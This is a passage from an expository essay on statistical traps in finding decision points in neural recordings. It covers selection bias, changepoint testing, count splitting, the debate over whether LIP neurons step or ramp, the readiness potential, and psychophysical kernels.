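A decoder could therefore predict the choice with 83% accuracy at the first moment, before any evidence has arrived. Holding out trials wouldn't expose the mistake, because the researcher treats the test trials the same way.

### When each trial has its own decision time

A researcher can easily choose a fixed layer or moment in one set of data and keep it for the test. But according to many claims, the decision comes at a different time on each trial. The researcher can still fix the rule for finding that time before the test, but has to apply the rule to each test trial, so the test data determine both where to look and what the researcher finds there.

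Suppose each test trial contains 20 changes in preference that are all independent noise. The researcher finds the largest rise on each trial, aligns the trials at that moment and averages them. The average shows a sudden step of about 1.9 standard deviations, with almost no change on either side. The same step would appear in any number of new trials analysed this way.

Geneticists face this problem when they estimate each cell's stage of development from its gene activity and then test which genes change with that stage. Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022) explain in *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data* that splitting the cells into two groups doesn't help, because the stages of the cells in the test group still have to be estimated from the data being tested. In another example, they simulated the activity of five genes in 500 cells, all drawn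 from the same distribution, and used an algorithm to sort the cells into two groups. All five genes then appeared to differ between the groups. Sorting trials into "early deciders" and "late deciders" and then comparing their neural activity carries the same risk.

One solution is to estimate the decision time from half of the neurons and look for the jump in the other half on the same trial. Noise specific to individual neurons will not line up across the two halves, but a jump in both could still come from noise the neurons share, such as a general change in arousal.

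### Testing a changepoint on the data that revealed it

Sometimes a researcher has only one recording of an event and can't hold any of it out for testing. A changepoint search looks for times when the average level of a series shifts. A simple version compares the average before each possible time with the average after it and reports the time when the difference is largest relative to its expected noise. An ordinary test of that difference is misleading because the search selected it for being large.

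Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten (2019), in *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection*, correct for the search by asking a narrower question. Among all the datasets in which the search would have reported this changepoint, how often would noise alone produce a difference at least as large as the one observed? One version of their test works as follows:

1. Calculate d, the difference between the average of the h readings before the changepoint and the average of the h readings after it.
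2. Imagine other values of d by shifting the two sets of readings up or down, with everything else about the data unchanged.
3. Find the set S of values for which the search would still report the same changepoint.
4. Calculate p = P(|D| ≥ |d|, given that D is in S), where D follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2σ²/h, and σ² is the noise variance of a single reading.

Suppose noise gives D a standard deviation of 0.1, and the search reports this changepoint only if the difference is at least 0.2 in either direction. For an observed difference of 0.25, an ordinary test gives p = 0.012. But noise alone produces a difference of at least 0.2 only 4.6% of the time, so the corrected p-value is 0.012/0.046, or about 0.27. An observed difference of 0.4 would still be convincing, with a corrected p-value of about 0.001.

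In simulations with 2,000 readings and no real change, the corrected tests, unlike ordinary ones, kept false positives at the intended rate. Jewell and colleagues also tried searching the odd-numbered readings and testing on the even-numbered ones. This was valid, but it missed more real changes because the search had only half the data. *Post-selection inference for quantifying uncertainty in changes in variance* (Carrington and Fearnhead, 2024) extends the approach to changes in variability, which could be useful if a commitment makes neural activity steadier without changing its average.

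The method of Jewell and colleagues assumes independent noise around a level that stays constant between changepoints, and they call the noise assumptions critical to their proof. A random walk violates these assumptions badly, because each step affects all later readings. If a researcher estimates the noise from the differences between successive readings, the typical gap between the averages of two neighbouring windows of 50 readings in a walk is about 40 times what noise alone would produce under the test's assumptions. The test would therefore give a highly significant result at almost any time the search picked. The tally's average does differ between the two windows, but it can change without a decision.

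### Splitting the spikes themselves

Neufeld and colleagues propose another way to get two datasets from one, which they call count splitting. It is a form of data thinning, and it can be applied to spikes as well as genes. For each spike, the researcher tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability ε. Spikes with heads go into the search set and the rest go into the test set. If X is the number of spikes that a neuron fires in some interval, then

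X_search ~ Binomial(X, ε) and X_test = X − X_search.

If spikes occur at random at a given rate, without affecting each other, their count X follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. The two new counts are then independent and also follow Poisson distributions, with means ελ and (1 − ε)λ. The researcher can use the first set to find a separate decision time for each trial, then look for a jump at that time in the second set. A false jump caused by a chance cluster of spikes in the first set will not recur in the second.

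A higher ε makes the search more accurate and the test weaker. Neufeld and colleagues recommend 0.5.

The independence holds only for Poisson counts. Suppose a neuron always fires exactly ten spikes in an interval. If seven go into the search set, the test set must contain three, so each count completely determines the other. Neufeld and colleagues derive the correlation for counts that vary more than Poisson counts do. With an even split, their formula reduces to

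correlation = (F − 1) / (F + 1),

where F is the variance of the original count divided by its mean. For a Poisson count, F is 1 and the correlation is zero. If F is 1.5, the correlation is 0.2, and if F is 2, it is 0.33. As F grew in their simulations, the results came to resemble those of ordinary double dipping.

*Negative binomial count splitting for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2023) provides a version for counts that follow the negative binomial distribution, a standard model of such extra variation, but the researcher has to estimate how large the variation is. Even with the right value, the method can produce more false positives when counts are correlated, because it thins each count separately. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) simulated 50 correlated counts and found that false positives increased with the correlation.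 Neurons in the same brain area often fluctuate together, so this problem is likely to affect recordings of decisions.

Count splitting doesn't help much with language models. Their activations aren't counts and contain no recording noise, since the same text gives essentially the same activations every time. Researchers can usually generate new prompts instead.

### A false decision point that replicates

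None of these methods detects definitional circularity. Suppose a researcher applies the last-switch rule to 500 random walks, preregisters the resulting pattern as a prediction, and then applies the same rule, unchanged, once to 500 new walks. Every new walk has a last switch, the median time is almost the same, and the apparent groups of early and late deciders appear again.

Thinning the spikes wouldn't reveal the problem either if both halves tracked the walk closely. A larger held-out set would only confirm the pattern more precisely.

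## Comparing the decision account with rival explanations

A pattern can replicate perfectly and still have nothing to do with a decision. To test whether it does, researchers write the decision account and its rivals as models, fit them all to the same recordings and compare the fits. But some model in any set will fit best, just as some jump in a random walk will be the largest, so the best fit is little evidence for the decision account if the rivals were weak. Two long disputes in neuroscience were largely about this problem.

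### Steps that average to a ramp

Many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of a monkey's parietal cortex, fire more when the monkey is about to look at a particular place, called the neuron's response field. In the standard experiment, the monkey judges moving dots, as in the invented experiment described earlier, and answers by looking at one of two targets, one of which is in the response field. Averaged over trials, the neuron's firing rate ramps up before the monkey chooses that target and ramps down before it chooses the other. Stronger motion makes the ramps steeper. Neuroscientists commonly interpreted them as evidence adding up towards a threshold.

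The average could ramp even if no single trial did. Suppose that on every trial a neuron jumps from 20 to 40 spikes per second, at a random time between 200 and 600 milliseconds. The average rate at any moment is

20 + 20 × (share of trials that have already jumped).

If all jump times are equally likely, the firing rate averaged across trials is 25 at 300 milliseconds, 30 at 400 and 35 at 500. The average forms a straight ramp, even though the neuron never fires at a rate of 30 on any trial.

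### Stepping against ramping

Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, turned the two possibilities into models and fitted both to 40 LIP neurons whose average firing rates ramped. In their stepping model, the firing rate starts at a neutral level and jumps once, up or down. The motion of the dots affects the direction and timing of the jump. In their ramping model, the rate follows a random walk with a drift that depends on the motion, and once the rate reaches an upper bound, it stays there. In both models, spikes occur at random around the current rate. The researchers did not use the monkey's choices to fit the models.

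Nobody can observe the underlying rate, so each model's score has to take into account all the paths that the rate might have followed. Latimer and colleagues did this by simulation and compared the models using the deviance information criterion (DIC). If D is −2 times the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the observed spikes, then

DIC = average D + (average D − D at the average parameter values).

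The averages cover all parameter values that are plausible given the data. A lower score is better, and the term in brackets penalises flexibility. Stepping scored better for 31 of the 40 neurons. If we count only differences larger than 10, a common threshold for strong support, stepping scored better for 25 neurons and worse for 6.

When Latimer and colleagues also aligned the trials to the inferred step times, the neurons' preference for one choice appeared abruptly. This is weak evidence, because aligning noise to its largest rise also creates a step, and the researchers accepted that such plots couldn't rule out ramping. The inferred direction of the step is better evidence, because it predicted the monkey's choice more accurately than the neuron's spike count did.

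### The time window

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making”*, objected that discrete steps in firing rate conflicted with other experiments. If LIP neurons all stepped at the end of the decision, the steps should be obvious when trials are aligned to the monkey's response. But in an experiment where monkeys responded as soon as they were ready, average firing rates ramped, and on slow trials they did not stay at a neutral level until the end.

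The population's activity could ramp even if each neuron steps, as long as the neurons step at different times. Shadlen and colleagues answered this with experiments in which monkeys saw a sequence of shapes, each worth a certain amount of evidence. LIP neurons changed their firing gradually, shape by shape. If these changes were a mixture of single steps, later shapes should have had less effect, because more of the neurons would already have stepped, but the effect did not shrink.

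Shadlen and colleagues also argued that the comparison was unfair. The recordings covered 500 to 1,000 milliseconds of motion, but the monkey probably used only part of that time. From later tests of the same monkey, they estimated that it accumulated evidence for about 250 milliseconds. For the sessions that Latimer and colleagues had analysed, plausible estimates ranged from 70 to 310 milliseconds. Accumulation could therefore start at different times on different trials. The stepping model allowed a jump at any time, but the ramping model fixed the time at which the ramp began, so a short ramp that began late would look more like a step.

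Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2016), in their *Response to Comment*, replied that these objections concerned conclusions they had not drawn. They had claimed only that stepping was a better statistical description than diffusion to a bound for most of the neurons. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison, but the title of their original paper refers to spike trains that "reveal discrete steps". Establishing that neurons step requires more than showing that stepping fits the data better than one version of ramping.

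### A ramp that could not level off

In *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016) described a flaw in the version of ramping used in the contest. Its random walk had no lower bound, only an upper one, so it could keep falling when the evidence favoured the other target. The model converted negative values into firing rates near zero, but real LIP neurons often level off at around 10 spikes per second on such trials.

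Suppose a neuron fires five spikes in the last half second of a trial. The chance of exactly five is about 18% at a steady 10 spikes per second, but about one in 400 million at 0.1 spikes per second. Setting the stepping model's lower level to 10 spikes per second could avoid this very low probability. The ramping model could avoid it only if its rate fell too slowly, or if the rate rose to the upper bound on some trials when the motion strongly favoured the other target.

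Zylberberg and Shadlen tested this explanation with simulated data. They first generated spikes from the unmodified ramping model, and the comparison correctly favoured ramping with one exception. They then added a constant 10 spikes per second to the simulated rates, and the comparison strongly favoured stepping, even though the data still came from a ramping process.

The real neurons fitted this diagnosis. The model comparison favoured ramping for five of the nine neurons whose estimated lower level was below 2 spikes per second, but for only four of the other 31. Latimer and colleagues had also analysed 16 neurons from an older experiment and classed 12 as stepping. When Zylberberg and Shadlen randomly removed enough spikes to bring the lower level down, eight were classed as stepping and eight as ramping. Zylberberg and Shadlen concluded only that there was no compelling evidence for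 stepping. They did not build a corrected ramping model, and these results do not prove that the neurons ramped.

Zoltowski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, built a more flexible ramping model and compared it with a stepping model. They first gave both models a more realistic description of spiking, and the stepping model was still the better fit for more neurons. They then let the ramp level off above zero and made the firing rate less sensitive to the underlying signal as that signal rose. This ramping model accounted for roughly as many neurons as the stepping model.

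| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Stepping against a ramp without a lower plateau (Latimer and colleagues) | Stepping for 31 of 40 neurons |
| The same models, 16 neurons from an older experiment (Latimer and colleagues) | Stepping for 12 |
| The same 16 neurons with fewer spikes (Zylberberg and Shadlen) | Stepping for 8 |
| Both models with more realistic spiking (Zoltowski and colleagues) | Stepping for more neurons than ramping |
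| Stepping against a ramp with a plateau and a compressed output (Zoltowski and colleagues) | Roughly equal numbers |

For many neurons, the best version of the improved ramp was very noisy, which makes the models harder to tell apart. A random walk without drift takes an average of a²/σ² seconds to move a distance a from its starting point, where σ² is its variance per second. Doubling σ therefore cuts this average time to a quarter. If a neuron fires 30 times per second and the walk crosses from one level to another in 30 milliseconds, the neuron fires only about one spike during the crossing. No analysis of that neuron alone could reliably distinguish such a ramp from a step.

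### Testing the comparison itself

The simulations by Zylberberg and Shadlen are an example of a model recovery test. The researcher generates data from each model in turn, runs the whole comparison on them and counts how often it picks the model that produced the data. These counts matter a great deal for interpreting a result such as 31 out of 40. If f is the true share of stepping neurons, h the share of stepping neurons that the comparison classes correctly, and a the share of ramping neurons that it misclasses as stepping, then

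observed share = f·h + (1 − f)·a, so f = (observed share − a) / (h − a).

Suppose h is 90%. If a is 10%, an observed share of 77.5% implies that about 84% of the neurons really step. If a is 70%, the same share implies only 38%, and with 40 neurons the margin of error covers everything from 0 to 100%. If a is also 90%, the comparison gives the same result whichever model is true, so the formula divides by zero.

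The original ramping model had passed a recovery test, but data simulated from that model could not contain the late spikes that caused the trouble. The researcher should therefore also simulate plausible variants that are not among the fitted models, with plateaus, varying start times and realistic noise. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, which reports a different experiment, gives further reason for caution. It classed about half of single trials as ramps and half as steps, and cites a suggestion that different sampling distributions can reverse the classification of synthetic data whose origin is known. It relied on other evidence to argue for slow ramps.

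Comparing models ranks them but doesn't show whether any of them fits the data well. To check absolute fit, the researcher simulates data from each fitted model and compares the simulations with the real recordings, preferably on features that the fitting did not target. Latimer and colleagues did this for the average firing rate and its variance across trials.

| Feature | R² for stepping | R² for ramping |
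|---|---|---|
| Average rate over time | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Variance over time | 0.40 | −0.49 |

R² is 1 for a perfect match and negative when a model does worse than a flat line at the data's average. The ramping model's predicted variance rose on trials where the real variance fell. Latimer and colleagues counted this as evidence for stepping, whereas Zylberberg and Shadlen attributed it to the model's lack of a plateau, which made it mix nearly silent trials with very active ones. When a rival model fits this badly, the researcher should look for a better version of it before choosing between the explanations. The stepping model's R² of 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.45, also left much of the variance unexplained.

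Another approach is to fit one flexible model instead of choosing between two fixed ones. *Learning non-stationary Langevin dynamics from stochastic observations of latent trajectories* estimates a landscape that, together with noise, determines how the neural signal moves. On a uniform slope, the signal drifts steadily towards a boundary, which produces a ramp. With a barrier on each side, the signal stays in the middle until noise carries it over one of them, which produces something close to a step. The method correctly recovered both kinds of landscape from synthetic spikes. It also allows shapes in between, so a neuron that fits neither description doesn't have to be classified as ramping or stepping.

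### Hundreds of neurons at once

One neuron fires too few spikes for its rate to be measured at every moment of a trial, but a large group may fire enough. Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, compare this to watching a flock turn instead of a single bird. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded up to 203 LIP neurons at once in monkeys that could respond when ready. They used fixed weights to combine the neurons' activity at each moment into a single number. They chose the weights in several ways, including fitting them so that the combined activity approximated a ramp, and averaging the neurons whose response fields covered one of the targets. The different weights gave similar signals, which wandered up and down within single trials and gradually spread apart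 across trials.

Steinemann and colleagues compared these signals with a random walk. The variance of a random walk grows in proportion to time, and the correlation between its value at time s and its value at a later time t is √(s/t). The correlation between the values at 100 and 400 milliseconds after the start is 0.5, and between those at 300 and 400 milliseconds it is 0.87. After allowing for smoothing and other noise, they found a very similar pattern of correlations in the recordings. The variance also grew, but more slowly towards the end. They attributed this slowing to the upper bound and the limited range of firing rates.

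However, these two checks cannot exclude a step. A signal might stay at zero until a random time and then jump by an amount a, up or down with equal probability. If F(t) is the probability that it has jumped by time t, its variance is a²·F(t). The correlation between its values at an earlier time s and a later time t is √(F(s)/F(t)), because any jump that has happened by s is still present at t. If all jump times are equally likely, F(t) grows in proportion to t, and both formulas match those of the random walk. The researcher would have to look at the signal's full distribution to tell the two apart. When the signal has jumped in half of the trials, a stepping signal has three possible values, while a random walk follows a bell curve.

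Higher values of the signal also predicted more choices of the corresponding target and faster responses, and this link strengthened as the trial went on. Once Steinemann and colleagues accounted for the signal at 550 milliseconds, earlier values added much less to the prediction. This is expected if the signal accumulates evidence, because its later value includes what came before. A lasting jump could produce a similar result, so the better argument against a single jump is still that LIP neurons give graded responses to each successive shape. eLife, which published the recordings, assessed the evidence as "convincing" support for the idea that LIP populations encode the accumulating signal. The population could do so even if individual neurons stepped at different times, a possibility Latimer and colleagues raised in 2015.

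The categorical event may occur outside LIP. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* compared LIP with the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements. Average activity was similar in the two areas, but the dynamics on single trials differed, and the colliculus produced a large burst that began about 150 milliseconds before the eye movement. According to Steinemann and colleagues, the colliculus stops the accumulation in LIP. If so, both sides of the original dispute could have described LIP accurately without finding where the decision ended.

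### A rival without a decision

In the stepping model, the monkey commits to a choice when the activity jumps, and in the ramping model it commits when the activity reaches an upper bound. Because both models build in the possibility of a categorical decision, comparing them could not show that the monkey made one, whichever model fit better. The comparison left out a model in which the monkey keeps a tally of the evidence but never commits.

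A perfect tally of this kind makes a prediction about accuracy. Over time t, the evidence adds up in proportion to t and the noise in proportion to √t, so the tally has the right sign with probability

accuracy(t) = Φ(c·√t),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value and c depends on the strength of the motion. A monkey that was right 76% of the time after 500 milliseconds should be right 84% of the time after a full second. In the sessions that Latimer and colleagues analysed, accuracy did not change over this range, as Shadlen and colleagues pointed out. This counts against a perfect tally that runs until the dots disappear.

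It doesn't count against a leaky tally, which gradually loses old evidence as new evidence comes in. Its accuracy also levels off, though it never commits to anything. A comparison meant to establish a decision point should therefore include a leaky tally, and should use simulations to check that it can tell this tally from one with a bound. The model that Luo and colleagues fitted to rats also has commitment built in, since each neuron's relation to the tally changes at the bound, so its commitment times needed the separate test against behaviour. (Whether monkeys need LIP for their choices at all is a question for inactivation experiments.)

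A better experimental design can provide some of the missing information. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) trained monkeys to look at a neutral target when they had finished deciding, and to report the direction of the dots only later. The first eye movement shows roughly when the decision ended without relying on a model of the neurons, although the monkey may finish deciding some time before it moves its eyes.

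### The build-up before a voluntary movement

In the LIP experiments, the dots give the researcher a known starting time. Spontaneous movements don't have one, so researchers usually align recordings to the movement and average the activity before it. This reveals the readiness potential, a slow negative shift in electrical activity recorded at the scalp that begins a second or more before a voluntary movement. Kornhuber and Deecke described it in the 1960s.

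Libet, Gleason and colleagues made the readiness potential famous in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity* (1983). They asked people to move a hand whenever they felt like it while watching a spot circle a clock face. People then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. The reported time averaged about 200 milliseconds before the movement. When the movement was unplanned, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before it. Libet and colleagues inferred that the brain had started the action about 350 milliseconds before the person was aware of intending it.

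The inference requires that the start of the averaged build-up marks a real event on single trials, and that this event starts the movement. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) offered a rival in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*. In their model, a signal x changes at each small time step Δt according to

change in x = (I − k·x)·Δt + noise.

The constant I is a weak push towards moving, which comes from the instruction to move at some point. The leak k pulls x back, so x fluctuates around the level I/k, below a threshold. A movement follows when the fluctuations carry x over the threshold. This crossing is the model's decision point, and it comes shortly before the movement. Nothing special needs to happen earlier, when the average starts to rise.

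### Averaging backwards from a threshold

Let m be the level around which x fluctuates, θ the threshold and τ = 1/k the time over which fluctuations fade. Suppose a researcher picks out every moment at which x equals θ, and averages the values from s seconds earlier. Once x has been fluctuating for a while, the result is

average = m + (θ − m)·e^(−s/τ).

After reaching θ, x tends to fall back to m along this curve. Fluctuations of this kind have the same statistics when time is reversed, so the average approach to θ follows the same curve in reverse. With τ equal to one second, the average reaches 14% of its final height two seconds before the selected moment, 37% one second before and 61% half a second before. Counting only the first time x reaches θ lowers the earlier values and makes the final rise steeper, but the average still rises beforehand. An average around randomly chosen moments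 would be flat.

Like the time at which a decoder first beats chance, the apparent onset of this build-up depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose the threshold is two standard deviations above m, and the researcher dates the onset to when the average exceeds m by two standard errors. With N trials and no recording noise, the onset comes

s = (τ/2)·ln(N + 1)

before the selected moment. For τ = 1, this is 1.9 seconds with 40 trials and 3.0 seconds with 400.

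If this explains the readiness potential, the 350-millisecond gap between its onset and the reported intention is not evidence of an unconscious decision, because the onset is a feature of an average and need not correspond to an event in the brain. The reported time of the intention could even be close to the threshold crossing. Something unconscious could still trigger the movement, but the onset of the average can't establish that.

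### What the noise account does and doesn't explain

A model can reproduce the shape of a curve without describing its cause, and the exponential above would fit many slow build-ups. Schurger and colleagues therefore tested another prediction of their model. They played clicks at unpredictable times while people waited to move, and asked them to respond to each click as fast as possible. If x was near the threshold when a click came, the response should be quick. Fast responses did follow a slow negative shift that began before the click, and slow responses did not.

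The computer chose when to play the clicks, so averaging backwards from spontaneous movements did not produce this shift. But another possible explanation is that people reacted faster when they were already preparing to move, whether that preparation came from noise or from a definite earlier event.

In *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) raised a related difficulty. They argued that the evidence that random fluctuations play a role was only indirect, that the constant push I was the larger input in the original model, and that a model without noise during the accumulation could explain the data in a similar way. This is again the problem of model recovery. If steady ramps with different slopes and noisy walks around one slope produce waiting times with the same average and spread, fitting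 those two features won't show which process produced the data.

Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared arbitrary choices between charities with choices that affected real donations. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was absent or much smaller before the ones that mattered. So even if it did mark a decision, it could not be a general marker of decisions. Gavenas, Rutishauser and colleagues (2024), in *Slow ramping emerges from spontaneous fluctuations in spiking neural networks*, found that a simulated network of spiking neurons produced slow ramps before threshold crossings without any change in its input. This makes it more plausible that noise produces the readiness potential, but it doesn't establish that human brains work this way.

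### Trials without an action

Averaging backwards from movements leaves out periods that did not end in a movement. Suppose a researcher finds a build-up before 90 of 100 movements, but also finds it in 300 of 1,000 comparable periods that did not end in a movement. A movement followed only 90 of the 390 build-ups, or 23%, so the build-up would be a poor sign that a movement was coming, even though it is common before movements. To learn this, the researcher has to record continuously, define the build-up without using the movement, and search every period for it.

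*Brain preparation before a voluntary action* (Trevena and Miller, 2010) compared decisions to move with decisions not to move. People heard a tone and then decided whether to press a key. Electrical signals in the brain were no stronger before decisions to move than before decisions not to move. Trevena and Miller concluded that these signals are not specific to preparing a movement. A response to the tone or a general state of readiness might explain them. However, the experiment could have missed a small difference between the two kinds of decision.

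In *Do readiness potentials happen all the time?*, Travers, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2020) found evidence against the view that the readiness potential is only an average of ordinary fluctuations. They reasoned that, if this view were right, similar events should be common at other times. They used the average readiness potential as a template and searched whole recordings for stretches that resembled it. Most recordings contained some, but they were equally common whether or not the person was allowed to move. Stretches that matched the template well over time matched it poorly across the scalp, and vice versa. Simulated noise produced similar matches, so Travers and colleagues treated the matches in the recordings as false positives and concluded that the real readiness potential may be specific to voluntary action.

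This is a serious objection to a purely random account. It is weaker against a model in which the instruction to move raises the signal towards the threshold, because the signal should then be lower when movement is not allowed. The template is also an average over many movements, but single approaches to the threshold vary widely in shape, so the search might miss many of them. A fairer test would simulate the accumulator with realistic scalp noise, run the same template search on the simulated signal and count how many approaches it finds.

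A computer can also detect the readiness potential while the person is still waiting, so that the detection cannot depend on whether a movement follows. In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2016) showed people a stop signal when a computer detected the potential. People could still cancel the movement if the signal came more than about 200 milliseconds before it would have begun, even though the build-up had already started.

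## Testing whether later evidence still changes the choice

A stop signal tests whether a person can still cancel a movement. The matching test for a choice between two options is whether new evidence can still change it. If the choice is settled at time c, it should depend on evidence that arrives before c but not on evidence that arrives later.

The last-switch rule fails this test badly. In a random walk, the steps before the last switch add up to zero whichever side wins, so only the steps after it determine the outcome. If the last switch were a real decision point, the earlier steps would determine the outcome instead.

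### Measuring the weight of evidence

An evidence-weight curve, also called a psychophysical kernel, shows how strongly the evidence at each moment affects the choice. To estimate one for an animal that listens to clicks, the researcher aligns the trials at c and divides the time around it into short intervals. For each interval k, let xₖ be the number of right clicks minus left clicks, less the difference expected from that trial's click rates. Without this subtraction, late clicks would get credit for the effect of early ones, because a stream that favours the right usually does so throughout. Logistic regression then finds the weights w that best predict the choices:

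log[P(right) / P(left)] = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The constant b allows for a general preference for one side.

Suppose there is one interval before c and one after it, and x is either +1 or −1 in each. The table gives the number of right turns in 100 trials of each kind for two imaginary rats.

| Before c | After c | Rat that settles at c | Rat that never settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 73 | 88 |
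| +1 | −1 | 73 | 50 |
| −1 | +1 | 27 | 50 |
| −1 | −1 | 27 | 12 |

For the rat that settles, the log odds are ln(73/27), or about 1, and the later clicks make no difference, so the weights are 1 before c and 0 after it. For the other rat, the log odds are 2, 0, 0 and −2, so the weight is 1 in both intervals.

The curve is much less informative if the researcher aligns trials to the start of the stimulus. As a rough approximation, the average weight at any time is then

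weight before commitment × share of trials not yet committed.

If commitment times are spread evenly between 200 and 600 milliseconds, this average falls smoothly to zero, reaching half its starting value at 400 milliseconds. An animal that never commits but gradually stops paying attention could produce the same curve.

Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen (2008), in *Bounded integration in parietal cortex underlies decisions*, had monkeys judge moving dots and controlled how long the dots were shown. Brief pulses of extra motion influenced the monkeys' choices less when the pulses came later. Kiani and colleagues concluded that the monkeys sometimes committed long before the dots disappeared, and found signs of this in LIP activity. The weaker effect of late pulses was not enough to establish early commitment, because a monkey that gives more weight to early motion would also respond less to late pulses.

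### A commitment time for each trial

Luo and colleagues could align the curve to a separate time on each trial. Their rats kept their noses in a central port for 1.5 seconds, while clicks played from both sides for the last 0.2 to 1.0 seconds of that period. The two sides together averaged 40 clicks per second, split from 39:1 on the easiest trials to 26:14 on the hardest. Probes in 12 rats recorded from six regions of frontal cortex and striatum, averaging 318 neurons per probe per session. The main analyses used only neurons whose firing differed reliably between left and right choices, typically about a tenth of the total.

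Luo and colleagues first fitted a flexible neural network to the spikes and click times, but not to the rats' choices. The network described the activity of the recorded neurons as a point moving in two dimensions. At first the clicks largely determined how the point moved. Later it moved mainly under the neurons' own dynamics, in a markedly different direction. They proposed that this change marked a commitment to a choice.

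To date it on single trials, they used a simpler model, an accumulator with two bounds. Each neuron's firing rate depends on w·z plus a baseline, where z is the running tally and the weight w takes one value before z reaches a bound and another after it. A commitment therefore changes the pattern of activity across many neurons at once, which makes its time easier to estimate than it would be from a single neuron. (The model also accommodates both sides of the dispute over steps and ramps, since a neuron with a much larger weight after the bound appears to step.)

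Luo and colleagues placed commitment at the time when the model's probability that z had reached a bound exceeded 80%. They found such a time on about 35% of 55,057 trials. The times varied widely and were not locked to the start of the clicks, the end of the clicks or the movement. Some came more than a second before the rat left the port.

Luo and colleagues calculated the evidence-weight curve from the 9,397 trials with at least 0.2 seconds of clicks on both sides of the inferred time. Clicks before that time influenced the choice, but the weight of later clicks fell abruptly to zero. When they aligned the trials to the start of the clicks instead of the inferred time, the curve was smooth, with no abrupt drop.

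The smooth curve doesn't count against commitment. In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode underlie perceptual decision-making*, the 2023 preprint of the study, Luo, Kim and colleagues found that a flat curve best described both the start-aligned data and choices simulated from their model, even though the model commits at a bound. They point out that commitment is never certain in the model. The median probability of commitment was only 57% three quarters of a second into the clicks.

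### What went into the inferred time

This test is less independent if the inferred time already contained information about later clicks or the choice. In their discussion, Luo and colleagues describe the time as based on the clicks and the neurons' firing rates, but according to their methods section, they also used the rat's choice twice. They fitted the model to spikes and choices together, then calculated the probability of commitment on each trial from that trial's clicks, spikes and choice.

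The calculation uses a forward-backward algorithm, which Luo and colleagues describe in the preprint's supplementary methods. The algorithm passes through the whole trial in both directions, so spikes from after a given moment help determine whether the rat had already committed at that moment.

Using the choice to infer when the rat committed can remove some of the trials that would count against the claim. In the model, z stays at the bound once it gets there, and the choice is the side where z ends. If the rat turns left, the probability that it had committed to the right is therefore zero, however strongly the neural activity suggested it. If late left clicks reversed an apparent commitment to the right, the analysis would record either no commitment or a commitment to the left.

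Suppose, for example, that the activity looks committed on 2,000 trials, half to each side, and that late clicks favour each side equally often. The rat reverses on 20% of trials when the late clicks oppose the apparent commitment, and on 4% when they agree with it. Across all trials, it turns right 58% of the time after late clicks to the right and 42% after late clicks to the left, a difference of 16 points. Excluding the reversed trials shrinks the difference to 9 points. Using the choice would therefore hide only part of the late clicks' influence, so it can't by itself explain a fall to zero.

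Using the clicks to date the commitment creates a different problem. Suppose a researcher studies the idealised rat without a bound and dates its "commitment" to the moment when one side first leads by five. Eight clicks are still to come, about as many as Luo and colleagues' rats heard in 0.2 seconds, and each is equally likely to come from the left or the right. The other side wins only if it gets at least seven of the eight, which happens on 9/256, or 3.5%, of trials. The click that completes the lead always comes from the leading side, so the rat turns right 96.5% of the time if that click came from the right and 3.5% if it came from the left, a difference of 93 points. The same difference for the next click is only 5.5 points.

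The curve thus drops steeply at the inferred time, even though this rat counts all its clicks equally and never commits. A regression on every click in the trial would recover the equal weights, because the choice is the sign of the sum of the clicks. A regression limited to a short window around the inferred time might not recover them, especially if the rat's tally also contains internal noise.

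The real data show some sign of this effect. In the preprint, Luo and colleagues checked whether click fluctuations were correlated across time, but excluded those at the inferred commitment time. The excluded fluctuations were strongly correlated with those before commitment and strongly anti-correlated with those after it. The clicks were generated randomly, so these correlations presumably arose because the clicks had helped determine the inferred time.

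Selection is still unlikely to explain the whole result. Clicks and choices alone gave only a rough estimate of the commitment time, and the spikes made it far more precise, so much of the timing information came from the neurons. The sample was also large. If the next click came equally often from either side, comparing 9,397 trials by that click would give a standard error of about one percentage point, small enough to distinguish a 5.5-point difference from zero.

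### How far the model's checks reach

Luo and colleagues also computed the curve after shuffling the inferred times among trials, leaving the clicks and choices in place. This control tests explanations that depend only on time within the trial. If rats paid less attention to later clicks, the shuffled times would produce much the same decline as the original times. But shuffling can't distinguish commitment from an effect of using the clicks to infer the times, because it also breaks the link between each trial's clicks and its inferred time.

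To check the fitting, they simulated data from the fitted model using the real click trains, then refitted the model to those data from new starting values. They compared the neurons' recovered weights with the ones that had generated the data. This tests whether the fitting recovers the weights, and it supports the commitment times only indirectly.

On held-out trials, the model predicted the spikes better than a version in which each neuron kept the same weight throughout. In the preprint, Luo and colleagues report that it also did better than a leaky tally. The leaky model was otherwise identical to the constant-weight version, so it still had a bound at which it committed to a choice. Its worse fit therefore doesn't show that a tally without any commitment would fit badly, and earlier comparisons of steps and ramps had left out such a model too.

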